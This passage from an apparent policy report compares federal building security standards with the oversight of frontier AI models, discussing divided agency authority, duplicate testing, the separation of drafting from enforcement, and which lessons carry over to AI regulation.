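| Federal testing of frontier models | Adoption and cost | More than 40 evaluations, with no duty to repair anything |
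| White House Accord | Drafting, adoption and cost | No common minimum; company standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| State laws | Checking, and cost for the largest developers | Enforceable frameworks with limits that developers choose |
| EU high-risk standards | Drafting | One approved standard after almost 41 months |
| EU code of practice | Nowhere yet; checking has just begun | A code in ten months; no fine or order to change a model reported by 24 November |
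| Electricity before 2005 | Cost | Seven violations in the 2003 blackout that NERC could not punish |
| Electricity since 2005 | Drafting | A binding cold-weather standard after 55 months |
| Bills before Congress | Drafting and adoption | No federal authority over frontier models |

These problems need different solutions. Better drafting would do little for federal buildings, because tenants approved thousands of measures and then dropped them. Larger fines for AI companies would not have made the European standards bodies finish their work sooner.

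When a process stalls early, weaknesses at later stages can also go unnoticed. National authorities in Europe may turn out to be poor at checking high-risk systems, but nobody will know before the duties for those systems start in December 2027.

### Why authority gets divided, and what coordination can fix

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) argues that Congress will keep dividing authority among agencies and that coordinating them often works better than merging them.

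Authority can be divided in several ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do much the same job in antitrust. Fifteen agencies have related responsibilities for food safety. Border police and land managers have different missions but must work on the same land. The hardest cases arise when every agency must consent, as when a power line crosses federal land, because any one of them can block the project. Federal buildings have a similar problem because one tenant that withholds its share of the money can stop work that the others approved.

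Freeman and Rossi give several reasons why Congress divides authority. Members want power for the agencies their own committees oversee, which is consistent with the fact that eight committees might have claimed jurisdiction over the Great American AI Act. Lawmakers who trust different agencies may compromise by giving a job to both. Some may hope to make it harder for an industry to control its regulator. Often nobody plans the division, because each Congress adds duties to those that earlier ones assigned.

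The arrangement is then hard to undo, since committees, agencies and interest groups all defend their part of it. Congress did merge scores of agencies into the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Freeman and Rossi think only the sense of emergency made this possible. Even so, drug and immigration agencies kept disputing who was in charge of what, and disputes between merged agencies can continue inside the new one.

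Freeman and Rossi instead propose a range of coordination tools. Congress can allow or require one agency to consult another, or require it to get the other's consent. Some duties to consult are nearly vetoes, as under the Endangered Species Act, where an agency that disregards wildlife officials' advice risks penalties and may lose in court. Agencies can easily satisfy other duties with a formality, so Freeman and Rossi want them to consult early, set aside money for it, and answer each other's comments publicly in writing. Agencies can also write rules jointly or sign agreements, although the agreements are generally unenforceable. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, based a recommendation on their work.

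These tools also have drawbacks. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate may blur the executive's accountability and interfere with the president's control of those agencies.

A duty to answer in writing would have been useful in June 2026, because Commerce would have had to explain how it interpreted CAISI's test of Anthropic's model. But coordination does not help where no agency has the necessary authority. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, calls such a gap "underlap" and notes that scholars have studied it much less than overlap. American policy on frontier models suffers mostly from underlap.

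### When two agencies are better than one

Overlapping authority can be worth its drawbacks because it guards against one agency's failure. The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government in 1969, and Gersen compares it to fitting a car with both seat belts and airbags. In Freeman and Rossi's example, a Coast Guard inspection of an oil rig may find a fault that a lax offshore drilling regulator missed.

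The same reasoning applies to a captured agency, one that has come to serve the industry it regulates. An industry must spend more to win over several agencies than one. Divided authority also limits political pressure. The White House could stop CAISI's public reports, but it does not control Britain's AI Security Institute or New York's Attorney General.

Having several agencies test models adds protection only if the agencies make different mistakes. Suppose two agencies each miss one dangerous model in five. If their errors are independent, they will both miss only one in 25. If they use the same flawed test, they may both miss the same one in five, and the second agency adds expense but no protection. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois run this risk if they all rely on the same auditors.

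Unlike seat belts and airbags, people in agencies also react to each other. Each office may do less work because it expects the other to catch the problem, and if both miss it, the public may not know which one to blame. Gersen summarises a model by Michael Ting in which duplication helps when the agencies' aims are far from those of the legislators who set them up. When the aims are close, the agencies would have done roughly what legislators wanted anyway, so the loss of effort matters more. On this reasoning, a Congress that distrusts the administration's approach to AI has a better case for funding a second tester than one that agrees with it.

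Duplication also does little to help when the obstacle is cost. A second team of inspectors could confirm that a federal building needs stronger windows, but Agency C would still refuse to pay for them. With frontier models, testers can miss flaws and developers can be unwilling to pay for fixes. A second tester might find an attack that the first one missed, but the developer could still ignore both testers.

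### Must one body both draft and enforce?

The claim that standards stall when no single body both drafts and enforces them can mean either that giving one body both jobs is enough to prevent a stall, or that it is necessary.

Giving one body the jobs of both setting and enforcing standards does not seem to be enough. The Interagency Security Committee had both jobs on paper for 28 years, and tenants still carried out about 6 per cent of the measures that inspectors recommended. One could fairly object that the committee never really enforced anything, but that would mean the lack of penalties and money mattered more than who held the two jobs.

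OMB wrote the rules for agencies' use of AI and has real power over their technology budgets, but there is little sign that it has used that power to enforce the rules.

Combining the jobs also seems unnecessary. In federal information security, different bodies draft, adopt and enforce the standards, and the standards still bind agencies. Electricity is a mixed case because NERC both drafts standards and fines companies, but FERC makes the final decisions on both.

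Some separation is useful because it lets a regulated company argue its case before people who did not write the rule. Freeman and Rossi point to workplace safety, where one federal agency writes the standards and inspects workplaces, while a separate commission hears the cases against employers. A frontier developer in a dispute with the White House would have good reason to want a similar separation.

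The export directive of June 2026 shows that officials can also enforce without a published standard. The Commerce Department already had both the staff who tested models and the officials who could restrict them, but this did not lead to a written standard for other developers to follow.

The evidence for the claim is stronger on delays in drafting. FERC had to send the cold-weather standard back for each correction. The European Commission got its code of practice, whose authors it chose, much faster than the technical standards. But the European comparison is weaker than it looks, because the code postponed many hard questions and the Commission could have replaced the late standards itself.

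When drafters cannot agree on a standard, someone must be able and willing to finish it, but that person or body need not be the enforcer. When companies voted down the cold-weather standard, NERC's board adopted it anyway because FERC had set a deadline.

These cases are consistent with the claim that drafting, adoption, checking and punishment each need somebody with the power and the will to do the job, and that whoever decides on the penalty should not be the one who would face it. The cases differ in too many ways to prove a general law.

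### Federal buildings and frontier models compared

Frontier AI differs from federal buildings in ways that affect almost every part of how AI standards should be designed. The building standards are still an appealing model because they already have inspectors, written decisions and decades of experience.

| | Federal buildings | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule binds | Executive agencies | Private developers |
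| Source of authority | The president's control of the executive branch | A statute, a contract or the developer's consent |
| Who pays | Tenant agencies, from public budgets | Developers, in testing costs and delayed sales |
| Who bears the harm | Staff and visitors in the building | Mostly people with no connection to the developer |
| How well officials can measure the hazard | Attacks are hard to predict, but engineers can test a window | Results depend on the tasks, tools and number of attempts |
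| How fast the hazard changes | Slowly; inspectors return every three or five years in most ordinary buildings | Within months, as developers release new models |
| Who holds the technical knowledge | Government inspectors, with tenants' local knowledge | Mainly the developers |
| Secrecy | Outsiders cannot read the minimum measures, but tenants get the inspectors' findings | The benchmark and the federal framework are both secret, and developers have trade secrets |
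| Competition from outside the rule | None that matters | Foreign developers and open models |

Some differences may make AI easier to oversee. FPS inspectors made recommendations for more than 5,000 buildings in seven years. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought frontier regulators could focus on five to ten companies, because few others could afford the chips and electricity for training. A small, skilled office could know them all. He also suggested that governments deny large concentrations of advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight, a penalty with no counterpart for buildings.

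Belfield assumed that progress would continue to depend on ever more computing power. Better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many sites, would weaken his plan. Laws that cover models trained with more than a certain number of operations rest on the same assumption. He explains that governments use computing power as a stand-in for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. Officials scoring a building similarly use floor space and headcount, but they can also walk through it before deciding.

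### Lessons that transfer, and lessons that do not

The clearest lesson for AI is that a developer that wants to release a model despite a bad test result should have to give its reasons to someone who can reject them. Power plant owners now have to do this, but tenants in federal buildings do not.

Officials should also count fixes, as FPS does for its recommendations. CAISI has published no comparable count of problems found, fixed and left unfixed. It could publish those totals without describing any attacks.

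Deadlines need careful design because whatever happens when one is missed benefits someone. When tenants fail to answer, the old windows stay. When officials run out of time under the voluntary framework, the developer can release its model, and the same would be true under Gottheimer's bill. If a late review blocked the release instead, officials could hold up a safe model by being slow. A short extension for a specific, written reason would limit both the risk of releasing a model before its review is finished and the risk of delaying a safe one.

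Other lessons from federal buildings do not transfer to frontier AI. A president could tighten the building rules by signing another order, but he has no similar authority over private developers. A central fund could help tenants but would do little for large developers, who can usually afford the tests and mainly fear losing weeks to a rival. A rule that binds all the rivals would help ease that fear. The testing body is more likely than these developers to need public money.

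Deference to local judgement is also harder to defend for AI. Tenants know their building, and their own staff are usually among the people at risk. Developers know their models at least as well, but if a model helps someone poison a city's water, the victims are mostly strangers to the developer. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls a related problem "authority without consequence". His argument needs some caution because he works for a private company and wants the businesses that use AI to have the final say over what it does for them. Even he accepts strong controls on developers when a model's capabilities are the danger. A bank can refuse to let a model move money, but it cannot stop somebody else from using the same model against a water utility.

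An FPS inspector can see that a camera is missing, but a model tester may need the developer to supply a version without safeguards, explain how it works and admit what went wrong in training. Gersen makes a similar point about presidents, who depend on information from agency heads with reasons to slant it. A single official in charge of frontier AI would still need a legal right to test models, and employees would need protection when they report what the company left out.

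A fixed list of AI safety measures would also soon be out of date. A stronger window bought for a federal building this year will probably still be useful in 2030, but by next summer developers may have trained their models to pass this year's safety tests. Legislators could put the duty and penalties in the statute and let a technical body replace the tests every few months.

Finally, a developer under a strict rule can lose customers to a developer outside it, whereas a federal agency cannot lose its work to a less secure office building abroad. The European Union partly addresses this by applying its rules to any company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based. That does little about open models that people have already downloaded. The water utility needs protection from those models that does not depend on the developer, such as faster patches for its pump controls.
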